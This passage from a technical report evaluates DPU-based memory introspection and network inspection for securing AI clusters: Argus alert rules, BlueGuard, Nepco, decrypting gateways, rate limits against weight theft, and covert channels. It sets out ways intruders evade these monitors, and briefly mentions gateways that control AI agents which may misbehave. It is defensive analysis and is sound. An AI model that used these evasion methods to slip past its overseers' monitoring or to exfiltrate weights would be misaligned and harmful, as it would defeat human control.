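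| Functions that report network connections | 6 | 0.017 ms |
| Programs notified of keystrokes | 5 | 0.049 ms |
| Functions that filter network packets | 7 | 0.299 ms |
| Functions that receive terminal input | 11 | 0.304 ms |
| Table of system calls | 4 | 0.934 ms |
| Loaded kernel modules | 4 | 1.79 ms |
| Process list | 3 | 2.675 ms |
| User and group of each process | 4 | 4.477 ms |
| Files open in each process | 11 | 85.94 ms |
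| Memory regions of each process | 7 | 150.093 ms |

The slowest query takes almost 10,000 times as long as the fastest, mainly because it follows more pointers. It visits every process and then every memory region that the process uses, while the fastest reads a few fixed locations. Scanning an AI host with more processes than the test server would take longer, so these times don't predict query times on a particular cluster.

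RDMI was 9 to 58 times faster than LibVMI, mostly because it read memory directly through the network card. The switch contributed only a small part of the improvement. When a program on another server sent the read requests instead, the system was about half as fast as RDMI. This is encouraging for DPUs, which also run their searches in software but do not have to send each request across a network. In a separate experiment, RDMI caught every change by a rootkit that altered and restored kernel data 200 times a second.

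The prototype's switch uses Tofino, a chip that Intel has since stopped developing. A DPU is also more flexible than RDMI, which cannot compute a cryptographic hash of the kernel's code or search memory for complicated text patterns. Both are routine tasks for a DPU's Arm cores.

### The cost to the host

Reading a server's memory from the network card can slow the server's programs, because the card and the processors share that memory and a read can delay a program that needs it at the same moment. Liu and colleagues claim zero processor overhead, which is accurate because the card does the reading. Vendors often make the broader claim that monitoring from outside the host does not affect performance. NVIDIA, for example, describes Argus as working "without impacting system performance".

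Tests of RDMI used Redis, an in-memory database, and Nginx, a web server. When the test programs ran on the same machine, Redis lost 0.1% to 4% of its throughput and Nginx lost 0.4% to 5.1%. When requests came over the network, the losses ranged from 0.1% to 5.6%. RDMI's traffic used 0.3 to 1.91 gigabits per second in a test that matched LibVMI's highest scanning rate. A DPU would mostly avoid this network traffic because it reads memory over the server's internal connections and sends out only its findings.

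LibVMI did much worse, with losses of 20% to 60%, and used 10 to 14 of the server's 24 cores. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since LibVMI was inspecting 32 virtual machines on one server while RDMI was inspecting a single system without a hypervisor. Even so, LibVMI's overhead gives a cloud company good reason to move the work off its processors.

A commercial monitor would probably slow the host less than RDMI did. RDMI can repeat its process-list query hundreds of times a second, and a monitor that reads the list once a second would put much less load on memory. But Redis and Nginx are not much like model training. A training job does most of its work in GPU memory, which these scans do not read, but its hosts have to keep pace with one another, so a short delay on one can hold up thousands of GPUs. Operators should measure the slowdown on their own jobs before accepting any estimate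 of it, including an estimate of zero.

### App Shield and BlueGuard

App Shield uses a DPU to read a host's memory, as RDMI does with a switch. A programmer calls a function such as "get processes", and the library returns a list. On Linux hosts it can list processes and their threads, libraries and memory regions, as well as kernel modules, network interfaces and containers. It can also list network connections, a feature that NVIDIA still labels beta.

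Some of the library's most useful functions help little in an AI cluster. The library can scan a process's memory with YARA, a common format for describing malware, but only on Windows hosts, and AI clusters mostly run Linux. Another function compares a program's memory with hashes recorded in advance, which could reveal code an intruder has injected. NVIDIA offers only beta support for this even for single-threaded programs, and inference servers normally have many threads. The operator also has to record new hashes after every update to the program or its libraries.

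These functions read the contents of programs, while Argus, according to NVIDIA, extracts information only from kernel structures. That is better for privacy but leaves out much of the evidence of injected code.

The time each function takes also affects how often a monitor can use it. *Runtime Memory Introspection for Behavioral System Monitoring Using DPUs* describes a continuous monitor that Albanna, Choueiri and colleagues built with App Shield at the University of South Carolina. They found that listing processes and kernel modules was quick, while listing threads, libraries and Windows handles was slow. Their monitor therefore refreshes the quick lists often and runs the slow functions separately to avoid delays. This makes the scan interval, the time between two readings of the same part of memory, longer for threads, libraries and handles. A new process might appear in the monitor's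 records well before a malicious library inside an existing process. The researchers have not yet tried the system on real malware.

*BlueGuard* (Orenbach, Ailabouni et al., 2025) is designed to make DPU-based scanning faster. It can inspect virtual machines, the hypervisor beneath them and hosts with no hypervisor. It ran on a BlueField-2, one generation older than the card in NVIDIA's deployment guide. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at NVIDIA.

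BlueGuard gets much of its speed by wasting less time on the DPU. An ordinary program that reads host memory may have to go through the DPU's kernel and then wait for the reply. BlueGuard bypasses that kernel and does not wait, so a core can work on one virtual machine while a read from another is under way. This suits memory introspection because following a chain of pointers involves a lot of waiting, but the chains in different virtual machines are independent.

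BlueGuard also detects changes sooner by using what Orenbach and colleagues call delta introspection, which concentrates on differences from an earlier state. If a host has 800 processes and only three are new, a monitor can avoid most of the work by examining just those three. It still has to read enough memory to find them, because the host does not notify the card when a record changes.

Orenbach and colleagues report that BlueGuard detects changes 4.3 times faster than earlier work, with delays measured in microseconds, and can monitor tens of virtual machines at once without slowing the host. The speedup is plausible given RDMI's results, but an operator can't tell from a ratio what scan interval to expect on a large GPU server. The claim that the host doesn't slow down deserves more caution, because it comes mostly from employees of the company that sells the card, and Liu and colleagues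 measured small performance losses from the same kind of memory access. BlueGuard can also cut an infected machine off from the network, which makes fast detection more valuable but a false alarm much more harmful.

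## Turning memory contents into alerts

Most of what a DPU finds in a host's memory is harmless, so a monitor needs rules for what to report. DOCA Argus, the NVIDIA service the zero-trust deployment above installs on each card, can raise 14 kinds of alert. A few describe things intruders do that ordinary programs rarely do. Many of the others would also match everyday AI work, so an operator will probably have to adjust or turn off several before the alerts are useful.

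### From a memory read to an alert

In the invented theft, the attacker's job on host A opened a reverse shell to a rented machine. To find that shell, Argus first identifies the host's kernel version and loads a matching map of the kernel's records. App Shield needed an administrator to prepare this map. According to NVIDIA's July 2026 guide, Argus generates the map itself, and an administrator has to prepare it only if that fails. According to NVIDIA's release notes from earlier in 2026, Argus builds the map from the host's own kernel structures. An intruder who already controls the kernel could therefore alter those structures before Argus reads them.

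Argus then reads the process records by DMA and decodes them. For the shell, it can obtain the program's name (`bash`), process ID, parent process, user, container, command line and list of open files. Entry 0 in that list is standard input, where the shell reads its commands. In an engineer's shell it usually points to a terminal, but here it points to a network connection with the attacker's machine.

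Next, a policy engine compares the decoded activity with Argus's rules. The new process and the new connection each match an event rule, so Argus records them for information. Entry 0 matches an alert rule, so Argus also reports "Reverse Shell Detected" with high severity. Argus can detect any of this only if the shell is still open when it scans. Operators can set the pause between scans in milliseconds, seconds or minutes.

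The alert is a structured text message containing the time, the host's name, the remote address and port, and the name and hash of the container image, so an analyst can trace the connection back to a job. Argus also sends messages about its own condition, for example when a host has more processes or threads than the configured limit. These messages matter to security teams because Argus may not monitor the processes or threads beyond that limit.

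By default, the messages stay in a log on the card. To export them, the operator gives Argus the address of a forwarding program, such as Fluent Bit or Vector, which passes them to the database that the security team searches. NVIDIA's sample Fluent Bit settings accept messages on all of the card's network addresses without requiring a password, so anyone who can reach the port could send false alerts. The Vector sample is safer because it listens only on a local address.

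An operator would also want to filter the messages before exporting them. Argus reports metrics for each GPU once a second by default, which comes to 691,200 events a day from a host with eight GPUs.

The messages can contain secrets. NVIDIA's November 2025 guide lists events that include the commands people type, and engineers sometimes type passwords and access tokens into commands. Anyone who can search the exported messages may be able to read those secrets. The guide also claims that Argus reads only kernel structures, but it lists alerts about Bash, the usual Linux command line. Bash keeps its history in its own memory, so Argus probably reads more than the kernel's records.

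### The rules and ordinary AI work

The table groups the 14 alerts into families. NVIDIA's guide gives no false alarm rates, so the last column is an inference from how the rules and common AI software work.

| Alert | Evidence | Severity | Ordinary work that might trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden process | A process in a "hidden state" | High | Short-lived worker processes |
| Program or library that differs from the approved image | Hash or file size | High | Installing packages; compiling code during a job |
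| Approved program used unexpectedly | Command-line arguments or folder | High | Debugging; arguments that vary between jobs |
| Reverse shell | Standard input connected to a remote machine | High | Very little |
| Bash history cleared or disabled | Bash's history | High | Keeping a token out of the history |
| Change to executable memory | Permission to run code added or removed | Medium | Just-in-time compilation |
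| File contents may have changed | A file opened for writing has closed | Medium | Saving checkpoints and logs |
| Large connection | Bytes sent or received over TCP | Low | Loading data; saving checkpoints |
| Long connection | Time since Argus first observed it | Low | Training jobs that last for weeks |

The guide does not explain how Argus decides that a process is hidden. The obvious method is to compare the kernel's process list with its ID table, as described above. Training programs start and stop many small processes to load data, and one that ended between the two readings could look hidden. A second check would remove most of these false alarms.

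Argus reports the loading of a kernel module only as an event, which is surprising because rootkits such as Diamorphine are kernel modules. It would give a rootkit the same severity as a new driver. Its messages include the kernel's taint flags, which mark modules from outside the official kernel, but NVIDIA's own GPU driver sets one of these flags, so every GPU host will have it. Operators would do better to keep a list of expected modules and write their own alert for any module not on it.

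### Hashes and identical containers

Five of the 14 alerts depend on a baseline, which NVIDIA calls a runtime manifest. It lists the programs and libraries in an approved container image with their SHA-256 hashes, and can include their expected sizes, folders and command-line arguments. Nobody knows a practical way to make a malicious file with the same SHA-256 hash as an approved one.

When a program starts, Argus raises an alert if the program's hash isn't in the manifest. The attackers in the Ray clusters gave their programs the names of kernel processes, but renaming a program doesn't change its hash, so this rule should have caught them. An intruder can avoid it by using a tool already in the image, such as a download program. The hash then matches, but Argus raises a separate alert if the arguments or the folder don't match.

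Argus also raises an alert if a file's size differs from the approved size. This is probably a fallback for files it can't hash in full. Linux loads parts of a program into memory only as it needs them, so the DPU can't get the parts still on a drive by reading memory.

Baselines are attractive for AI clusters because many containers are identical. A company might run 500 copies of one inference server, and a single manifest would cover them all. NVIDIA argues that copies of the same image should behave consistently and predictably. This argument is convincing for inference servers, which may run the same few programs for weeks. It is weaker for research clusters, where engineers change their software daily and many containers install packages as they start. Someone also has to update the manifest for each new image, because a missed update could set off alerts from all 500 copies at once.

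Training jobs often start each process with its own number, port or job name, so some arguments change even when the software does not. If Argus requires an exact match, operators will have to leave those programs' arguments out of the manifest.

DOCA 3.5.0 added separate manifests for different containers in July 2026, according to NVIDIA's release notes. Before that, a tool approved for one container was presumably approved for every container on the host, so an intruder in an inference container could have used a compiler that only a training container needed.

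The biggest gap in this method is Python scripts, which make up most AI software. Running a script starts the Python interpreter, which is on the approved list. The manifest covers programs and compiled libraries but not scripts, so an attacker can change a script, or put malicious code in a model or dataset, without changing any hash that Argus checks. At Hugging Face, where the intrusion began with a malicious dataset, the rule would probably have detected only programs that the intruder started later. Malware that was already in the image when the operator recorded the baseline would also go undetected.

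### Code that appears while a job is running

PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building and training models, can speed up a model by producing machine code while the program runs, which is called just-in-time compilation. Most of this code goes to GPU memory, which Argus's memory rules do not appear to cover. But PyTorch may also compile a small library for the host's processors, save it in a temporary folder and load it. That library was not in the container image, so loading it should trigger a high-severity alert.

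The operator could compile the code in advance and put the results in the image, but this is impractical when the model changes often. Turning off library alerts for those containers is easier, but an attacker could then load a malicious library in them without triggering an alert.

Other compilers write machine code into memory and then give that memory permission to run. Argus raises a medium-severity alert when a region gains this permission, because attackers who inject code often do the same. An attacker can avoid the alert by requesting executable memory from the start. Argus reports such a request only as an event with a warning. On a host that does a lot of just-in-time compilation, neither message is much use without other evidence.

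App Shield Agent, an older NVIDIA program that runs on the DPU despite its name, checks code more directly. According to NVIDIA, an administrator first records hashes of the read-only memory pages of a process and its libraries. The DPU then regularly hashes the pages in use, every three seconds in NVIDIA's example, and counts how many match. If only 999 of a library's 1,000 pages in use match, the check fails.

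This can reveal that an attacker altered approved code after it loaded, which a hash of the original file would not. It could also raise a false alarm when an engineer uses a debugger, because debuggers commonly insert breakpoints by changing code in memory. The program watches one process and exits at the first failure, so it is more of a demonstration than a way to monitor a cluster.

NVIDIA's *Customer Affecting Changes* states that DOCA 3.6.0, released in October 2026, no longer supports the App Shield library. NVIDIA had told the library's users to move to Argus, but Argus's guide lists no comparable check of a running program's memory pages.

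### Engineers at the command line

The reverse-shell rule is the most specific of the 14. An engineer who logs in normally gets a shell connected to a terminal, so the login does not match the rule. A few services take their standard input directly from a network connection and might match, but an operator can identify them. An attacker can evade the rule by running a relay program between the connection and the shell, so that the shell's input comes from the relay. Argus would then have to detect the relay through the baseline.

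Debugging is more likely to set off the baseline rules. An engineer who opens Bash in a production container may be using an approved program in an unexpected way, and any tool the engineer downloads will be missing from the manifest. Argus would correctly detect a departure from the baseline, but an analyst would need login records or a note of planned maintenance to tell whether an engineer or an intruder caused it. Argus can't get either from the host's memory.

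Intruders clear Bash's history to hide what they did, but engineers sometimes disable it before typing a token. Argus supports only Bash, so an intruder can avoid these alerts by using another shell.

### Checkpoints and long connections

Argus raises a low-severity alert when a TCP connection carries more data than a threshold, with a separate threshold for each direction. A full training checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model can exceed ten terabytes, because it includes the optimiser's working values as well as the weights. Ten terabytes split over 250 hosts is 40 gigabytes per host. If a host saves its share every hour over the same connection, that connection carries 960 gigabytes in a day, almost as much as the terabyte of weights in the invented theft.

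The rule is more useful on inference hosts, which receive the weights at startup but normally send out only small replies. An outgoing threshold of 10 gigabytes would probably catch someone sending the full weights over one connection, but not someone splitting them across 1,000 connections of one gigabyte each. Argus links each connection to a process and one of its open files, so it may also omit connections that the kernel opens itself, as happens with some network storage systems.

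Saving a checkpoint can cause another alert, because Argus reports any ordinary file that may have changed after a program opened it for writing. Argus also hashes the file, although hashing a very large checkpoint from the card seems impractical. Log files would trigger this rule constantly, but NVIDIA lets operators turn off individual message types.

Training jobs keep connections open for as long as they run, which may be weeks. One of the reverse shells in the Ray clusters lasted 22 hours, so a threshold short enough to catch it would also flag the ordinary connections of any job that ran for a day. Argus measures a connection's age from when it first observes it, so restarting Argus may reset the count. Both connection rules would work better if they excluded known storage and training addresses, which a team can filter out after exporting the alerts.

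### Versions and supported systems

NVIDIA's documents disagree about which hosts Argus supports.

| Date | DOCA version | Changes and stated support |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.1.0 | Linux on x86 processors; tested only with the KVM hypervisor |
| November 2025 | 3.2.0 | Release notes add the Hyper-V and VMware ESXi hypervisors, Kata containers and beta support for Arm hosts; the service guide still lists only KVM and x86 |
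| December 2025 | 3.2.1 | Release notes extend Arm support |
| July 2026 | 3.5.0 | Service guide lists x86 and Arm, but still only KVM; release notes add GPU metrics and separate manifests |

NVIDIA's guide to 3.1.0 doesn't include the alerts for Bash history and changed files, but its guide to 3.2.0 does. The November 2025 contradiction is between the 3.2.0 guide and NVIDIA's release notes, both dated November 24. NVIDIA's notes for 3.2.1 and the later guide settled the Arm question, at least for NVIDIA's own Grace-based servers. The hypervisor question remained open in October 2026, when NVIDIA's guide still listed KVM as the only hypervisor the company had tested with Argus. Argus may well run on the other two, but an operator who uses them should test it first.

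The guides for 3.1.0 and 3.2.0 accept a BlueField-2 card, but the July 2026 guide requires a BlueField-3 or later. NVIDIA's download page, *DOCA Argus*, dates the first version to September 3, 2025, and version 1.5.0, which goes with DOCA 3.5.0, to September 7, 2026. NVIDIA's *DOCA Services* still rates Argus as beta, while it rates most of the other services it lists as ready for general use.

### Detectors that learn from memory

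Developers can train a machine-learning model on memory data from harmless and malicious programs instead of writing rules. NVIDIA did this for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment. NVIDIA's *Supercharge Ransomware Detection with AI-Enhanced Cybersecurity Solutions* describes how a DPU used App Shield to collect lists of processes, threads, libraries, open resources and memory regions. The DPU sent these lists to Morpheus, NVIDIA's security software, which ran the model on a separate server with GPUs.

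NVIDIA's *Example Ransomware Detection Morpheus Pipeline for AppShield Data*, from April 2023, detects changes in memory over time with a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The short version of the model uses three successive snapshots of memory at a time, first 1 to 3, then 2 to 4, and so on. Longer versions use five or ten snapshots, which provides more evidence but delays the first result.

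The main published result is a trial that FinSec Innovation Lab, a joint venture of Mastercard and Enel X, presented at an NVIDIA conference in 2023. Its model detected a ransomware attack in less than 12 seconds, and the lab isolated the virtual machine in time to save 80% of the data on the infected servers. NVIDIA's account describes a single attack and gives no false alarm rate, so it doesn't show whether the model can distinguish ransomware from other busy programs.

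An independent study, *Ransomware Detection using Process Memory* (Singh, Ikuesan and Venter, 2022), trained several kinds of model on the access permissions of each program's memory regions. Accuracy ranged from 81.38% to 96.28%, so even the best model misjudged almost four in every 100 samples. On a cluster where nearly every program is harmless, that error rate could produce far more false alarms than real ones. The just-in-time compilers used by AI software also create memory with unusual permissions, which might make that software harder to classify than the programs in the study.

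In a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Keizer trained models on memory and storage activity recorded by a hypervisor. A model that ignored the order of events did better than two kinds of model that used it. This raises some doubt about NVIDIA's emphasis on sequences, although the data were different. The models were inconsistent on ransomware that behaved in unfamiliar ways, which is a serious weakness because the main reason to use a learned detector instead of a list of known malware is to recognise new attacks.

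Ransomware is probably not the main threat to an AI cluster. NVIDIA's *Morpheus Models* also lists a model for detecting activity closer to what attackers did in the Ray clusters. It distinguishes cryptocurrency mining and other GPU malware from ordinary work such as training, but the list gives no accuracy for it. Argus has reported GPU metrics without a host agent since DOCA 3.5.0, so someone could try combining those metrics with this model. A miner that limits its own activity, as the Ray attackers' miners did, would be hard to detect.

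### What security companies add

In October 2025, the security company Trend Micro announced AI Factory EDR, which runs its own software on the BlueField card. Fluent Bit passes Argus's messages to that software, and Trend Micro compares them with its records of known threats. If Argus reports that a process connected to a certain address, for example, Trend Micro may know that criminals used that address last week. Trend Micro can also connect related alerts from different hosts, which no single card can do.

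Trend Micro says its product detects threats including stolen credentials, reverse shells and suspicious files. Argus already has a rule for reverse shells, but credential theft, step 4 of the invented theft, is hard to detect from a DPU. The announcement also mentions malicious models, but Trend Micro states that Argus never extracts user data, so the product could presumably recognise one only by a known hash or suspicious behaviour. Trend Micro published no detection or false alarm rates with the announcement. Its software also adds to the code an operator has to trust on the card.

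CrowdStrike's Falcon platform could add a different kind of context, because it already collects records from host agents, cloud accounts and login systems. If Argus reported an unexpected shell on host A, an analyst using Falcon might find that the engineer's account had just logged in from an unfamiliar country. That would help the analyst tell an intrusion from debugging, but this benefit is inferred from what Falcon does with other data, not measured.

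## Inspecting and blocking network and storage traffic

A DPU can find a reverse shell by reading host A's memory, but it cannot stop the shell that way. It can block the shell's traffic, because that traffic passes through the card. Software on the card can also look for attacks in the traffic, but it has time to examine only a small part closely.

### A packet's path through the card

Suppose the reverse shell on host A sends its first packet to the attacker's rented machine. The packet enters the card's hardware switch, which compares the packet's headers with a set of rules. Operators program these rules with DOCA Flow, NVIDIA's packet-processing library.

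In the rule system described in *XenoFlow* (Schrötter, Heimbrodt and Schnor, 2025), a "pipe" is a template for a table of rules. It lists the header fields to compare, the actions available for matching packets and the destination for packets that match no rule. Each entry in the table is one rule, such as "forward packets from host A to this storage server". The hardware can drop a packet, send it out of a port, pass it to another pipe or send it to the card's Arm cores.

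No rule matches the shell's first packet, so the packet takes the slow path, where software on the Arm cores checks it against the operator's policy. If the policy allows the connection, the software adds a fast-path rule that matches its two addresses, two port numbers and protocol. Otherwise, the software drops the packet and can add a rule to drop later packets from the same connection.

The card can also track connections by recording which machine opened each one and whether it is still open. A firewall with this record can let a storage server answer host A's request but reject an unexpected packet from the same server. NVIDIA describes such firewalls as one of the main uses of Flow.

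The fast path handles only fixed-length parts of a packet, such as addresses and port numbers, so it can't search the contents for a phrase. In *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis*, Lin, Meng and colleagues (2025) measured an average delay of 352 microseconds when adding a rule on a BlueField-3. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection carries 4.4 megabytes in that time, all of which would go through the Arm cores.

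A configuration mistake can put all traffic on the slow path. Schrötter and colleagues' first setup forwarded only about 100,000 packets a second because a software switch on the card sent every packet to an Arm core. Correcting the setting made forwarding almost 1,000 times faster.

### The time available for each packet

The smallest Ethernet packet takes up 84 bytes on the wire, including the required gap before the next packet. At 400 gigabits a second, one can arrive every 84 × 8 ÷ 400 = 1.68 nanoseconds. Larger packets leave more time between arrivals.

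| Packet | Bytes on the wire | Time at 400 Gb/s | Time at 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 84 | 1.7 ns | 0.8 ns |
| 1,500 bytes of data | 1,538 | 31 ns | 15 ns |
| 9,000 bytes of data | 9,038 | 181 ns | 90 ns |

The 16 Arm cores of a BlueField-3 run at about 2.1 gigahertz. If they split 400 gigabits a second of traffic equally, each core has about 490 nanoseconds, or just over 1,000 clock cycles, for each 1,500-byte packet. That is enough to check a few header fields but not to search the contents, which would take 3,000 cycles at two cycles a byte. For the smallest packets, each core has only about 56 cycles, which is less time than a single read from main memory usually takes.

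At 800 gigabits a second, the same cores would have half as long to process each packet. BlueField-4, which NVIDIA advertises at that speed, has faster processors. *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026) found that BlueField-3's memory was the bottleneck when its Arm cores handled communication between programs, and suggests that BlueField-4's better memory could help. But the general trend is unfavourable, because network ports keep getting faster while processor speeds have levelled off (Kfoury, Choueiri and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs*, 2024).

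Haryachyy (2026), in *Packet Filtering with VPP on BlueField-3 Arm Cores and 100G NICs*, ran a simple address filter on the Arm cores. The filter kept up with a full 100-gigabit port when packets were 256 bytes or larger, but with 64-byte packets it handled about 59 million per second, roughly 40% of what the port could carry.

The hardware switch is faster, but with only two rules, the card in Schrötter and colleagues' test still dropped packets above 96.7 million a second, or 92.8 million when the packets were slightly larger. At the lower rate, packets would have to average about 540 bytes to fill a 400-gigabit link, and most storage and training traffic uses larger packets. Schrötter and colleagues conclude that BlueField-3 can't reach its advertised 400 gigabits a second at any packet size, but their ports carried only 100 gigabits each, so the test doesn't show whether this is true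 for large packets. NVIDIA claims that BlueField-4 can enforce network and file rules at up to 800 gigabits a second, but doesn't give the packet sizes or the number of rules.

An operator must therefore choose what to inspect closely. The best candidates are the first packets of each connection and the traffic leaving the cluster, which is usually a small share of the total. Training data and GPU-to-GPU traffic usually get a header check at most.

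### Intrusion detection on the card

Lin and colleagues built an intrusion detector called Nepco that examines only the first five packets of each connection. It copies up to 128 bytes from each packet, and a small neural network searches them for short patterns. At the same time, another core adds a hardware rule that stops the connection's later packets from reaching the Arm cores. The prototype's rule discards those packets, so an operator using Nepco on a working network would have to change the rule to forward them or run Nepco on a copy of the traffic.

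Nepco handled up to 165 gigabits and 19.8 million packets a second on a BlueField-3. It classified each connection about 2.3 milliseconds after the fifth packet arrived. Thirteen cores run the neural network, so the card can classify at most about 5,600 new connections a second, and the tests went up to 5,000. Three larger models on the same card took almost 0.8 seconds per connection, and long queues formed at 500 new connections a second.

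The table gives Nepco's macro F1 scores on six public datasets. Macro F1 reflects both how often the detector is right when it picks a category and how much of that category it finds. It weights every category equally, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Categories | Nepco | Best earlier method designed for network hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted proxies | 10 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Malware families | 10 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
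| Types of service | 12 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Attacks on car chargers | 15 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Attacks on medical devices | 19 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Applications | 17 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

The comparison favours Nepco, because some of the earlier methods were designed to examine many more than five packets. None of the datasets comes from an AI cluster. An intruder who behaves normally for the first five packets has a good chance of escaping detection, especially on an encrypted connection, where those packets mostly set up the encryption.

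Published accuracy figures for such detectors can be badly inflated, because a model can learn which addresses the attackers used in a dataset instead of what an attack looks like. Lin and colleagues removed the addresses to prevent this. One competing model scored 0.90 with the addresses and 0.50 without them. Altered traffic can also fool Nepco. When the researchers randomised the 5% of bytes that most affected its output, its score on the car-charger data fell by half. Training on similarly altered data recovered most of the loss, but a real attacker might alter the traffic in some other way.

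Examining whole connections works better than judging packets one at a time. *FSNIC* (O'Cuill, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a detector on a network card with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The detector's accuracy rose from 86.92% for single packets to 97.68% for connections. Even the higher accuracy would probably cause too many false alarms on a busy cluster.

### What encryption and RDMA hide

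Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 95% of network traffic is encrypted. A card that only forwards an encrypted connection can't read its contents, but it can still read the addresses and port numbers and measure packet sizes and timing. It can often read the website's name too, because many programs send it before encryption begins.

This is enough to detect the crude version of the hypothetical theft. The encrypted weights look the same as an encrypted backup, but sending a terabyte to an unfamiliar address is unusual for an inference host that normally sends short replies. DOCA Flow can count the packets and bytes that match each rule, so the Arm cores don't have to read every packet to measure volume.

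RDMA traffic bypasses security software on the host, and its volume is usually far too great for a DPU's Arm cores to inspect. A DPU in the traffic's path could in principle read it, because the protocol has no encryption of its own. On Ethernet, RDMA travels inside ordinary network packets whose headers give the type of operation and the connection number.

*RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst et al., 2025) inspects the contents of RDMA packets at 100 gigabits a second using a detector built into an FPGA card. The detector examines each packet while other circuits process the headers, so it adds no delay. It looks for malicious executable programs, and detected 97.83% of packets that contained nothing else. The rate was 89.35% when the program was only part of a larger message. The researchers don't give a false positive rate. They trained the detector to distinguish malware from text files, spreadsheets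 and images, but RDMA traffic in an AI cluster consists mostly of long series of numbers, which might look more like a compiled program than a spreadsheet does.

The detector would not help against weight theft, because a back-end network is supposed to carry data like weights. Volume is also a weak clue there, since training hosts routinely exchange terabytes. An unusual pair of hosts is better evidence. If inference host B has never sent data to host C, a large transfer from B to C should trigger an alert even if its contents look normal.

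On NVIDIA's newest systems, BlueField Astra applies the DPU's network rules to the GPU-to-GPU network. According to NVIDIA, tenants can move data through the back-end cards but cannot access their management functions. An operator could use Astra to block the transfer from B to C, although controlling which hosts may communicate is much easier than inspecting what they send.

### Gateways that decrypt traffic

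A gateway can inspect encrypted traffic by splitting each connection in two. The program on the host makes an encrypted connection to the gateway, which decrypts and checks the data, then encrypts it again for the destination. The program must accept the gateway's certificate in place of the destination's, so an administrator usually has to change the host's list of trusted certificates.

DOCA Tower, part of NVIDIA's Sentry security framework, is a gateway of this kind for AI agents. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, an October 2026 post, describes Sentry as running on a BlueField-4 on the agent's only path to its model (NVIDIA, 2026). Tower is based on Envoy, an open-source program for relaying network traffic, and inspects messages in both directions. An AI-generated summary that NVIDIA published with the post adds that Tower decrypts the traffic and checks requests against the operator's rules.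 Argus supplies information drawn from memory about the container or virtual machine running the agent.

For example, a rule could stop an AI agent from using a tool if its container doesn't match the approved image. Tower doesn't rely on the agent to report its own actions, which helps if the agent is misbehaving. However, Sentry mainly controls an operator's own agents. In the Hugging Face intrusion, it might have helped OpenAI, which ran the models, but it would probably have been much less useful to Hugging Face, because the intruder didn't rely on Hugging Face's servers for its model.

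Decryption takes a lot of processing. Tetrate, which sells products based on the Envoy proxy, tested Envoy on a BlueField-3 in *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField*. With five-megabyte responses, one Arm core handled 6.6 gigabits a second, or 13.6 when the card's encryption hardware did part of the work. But the hardware improved throughput by only 11% for a firewall that read the contents of requests, because the Arm cores still had to do the reading.

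Even 16 cores at 13.6 gigabits a second each would handle only about 218 gigabits a second. A real gateway would be slower because it has to decrypt incoming data and encrypt it again, whereas Envoy generated the responses in this test and encrypted each byte only once. The throughput should be enough for text between AI agents and models, but not for all the traffic on a 400-gigabit card.

The operator also has to trust the gateway with everything it decrypts, including prompts, replies and access tokens. An intruder who took over the card could collect them all, and one who stole the gateway's signing key could impersonate almost any website to hosts that trust that key. Running Tower and Argus on the same card increases the damage a single flaw could cause, because Argus can access all of the host's memory.

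Decryption is less useful against a thief who encrypts the stolen data before uploading it, as the attacker on host B does. The gateway can remove the connection's encryption, but the data inside is still encrypted. It could block any upload it can't interpret, but that would also stop encrypted backups.

### How long it takes to steal a terabyte

Limiting the speed of outgoing traffic slows data theft even when nobody can read the contents. The time needed to copy out one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) depends only on the speed available to the thief.

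| Outgoing speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |

At 100 gigabits a second, the theft would probably be over before anyone read the first alert, but at 10 megabits a second, a security team would still have several days to respond even if it didn't see the alert until after a weekend. The delay is useful only if someone is looking, and a thief who halved the size of the weights would also halve the transfer time.

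The operator needs to limit outbound traffic for the whole cluster as well as for each host. If an attacker controls 250 hosts and each may send 10 megabits a second, together they can send 2.5 gigabits a second and finish the transfer in 53 minutes. The operator can enforce the cluster-wide limit at the cluster's connection to the internet or through software that coordinates the DPUs.

How much a bandwidth limit affects legitimate users depends on what the cluster sends. If a model writes 50 tokens (pieces of words) a second for each user, at five bytes a token, a limit of 10 megabits per second would allow 5,000 users at once. If the server wraps each token in a 200-byte message, as many services do in some form, the same limit would allow only 125. Sending tokens in groups would remove most of that overhead. A two-megabyte image, however, would take up the full 10 megabits per second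 for 1.6 seconds, and video would take longer.

Rate limits would most affect engineers who move large files. A ten-terabyte checkpoint would take 22 hours to reach another data centre at one gigabit a second, and 93 days at 10 megabits a second. The operator would have to allow exceptions, which an attacker could try to use. It would be safer to approve particular destinations for large transfers and require a second person to authorise any new one.

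A thief can also hide stolen data in the normal traffic of a large inference service. If the service sends 10 gigabits a second to its users, a thief who adds 1% to that traffic can remove a terabyte in 22 hours. A limit on total volume would be unlikely to catch such a small increase. Separate limits for each destination would catch a transfer to one rented account, but not one spread over hundreds of accounts posing as customers.

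### Making traffic reveal nothing

Programs can also leak data through traffic that the operator allows. A malicious program might send harmless packets with a short gap for a 0 and a longer gap for a 1. It could even signal by overloading the host's memory to slow down another program's packets. Most of these methods, called covert channels, are slow, but a password or encryption key is small enough to leak this way.

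*IOValve* (Lee, Drean et al., 2025) uses a DPU to prevent this kind of leak. It lets a company process confidential data on rented servers without trusting the servers' software or the cloud's network. The DPU must be the host's only network device, and the company supplies the DPU's software.

The host puts outgoing data in a buffer in its own memory, and the DPU collects the data by DMA. The DPU then sends encrypted messages of equal size at fixed intervals, adding dummy data when the host has too little to send. It communicates only with the company's own machines and with partner servers chosen at setup. An outsider watching the network therefore sees the same traffic pattern whatever the host is doing.

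To test for leaks, the researchers overloaded the host's memory and measured how long a small message took. With ordinary RDMA, the average time rose from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds, easily enough to carry a signal. With IOValve, it rose from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds.

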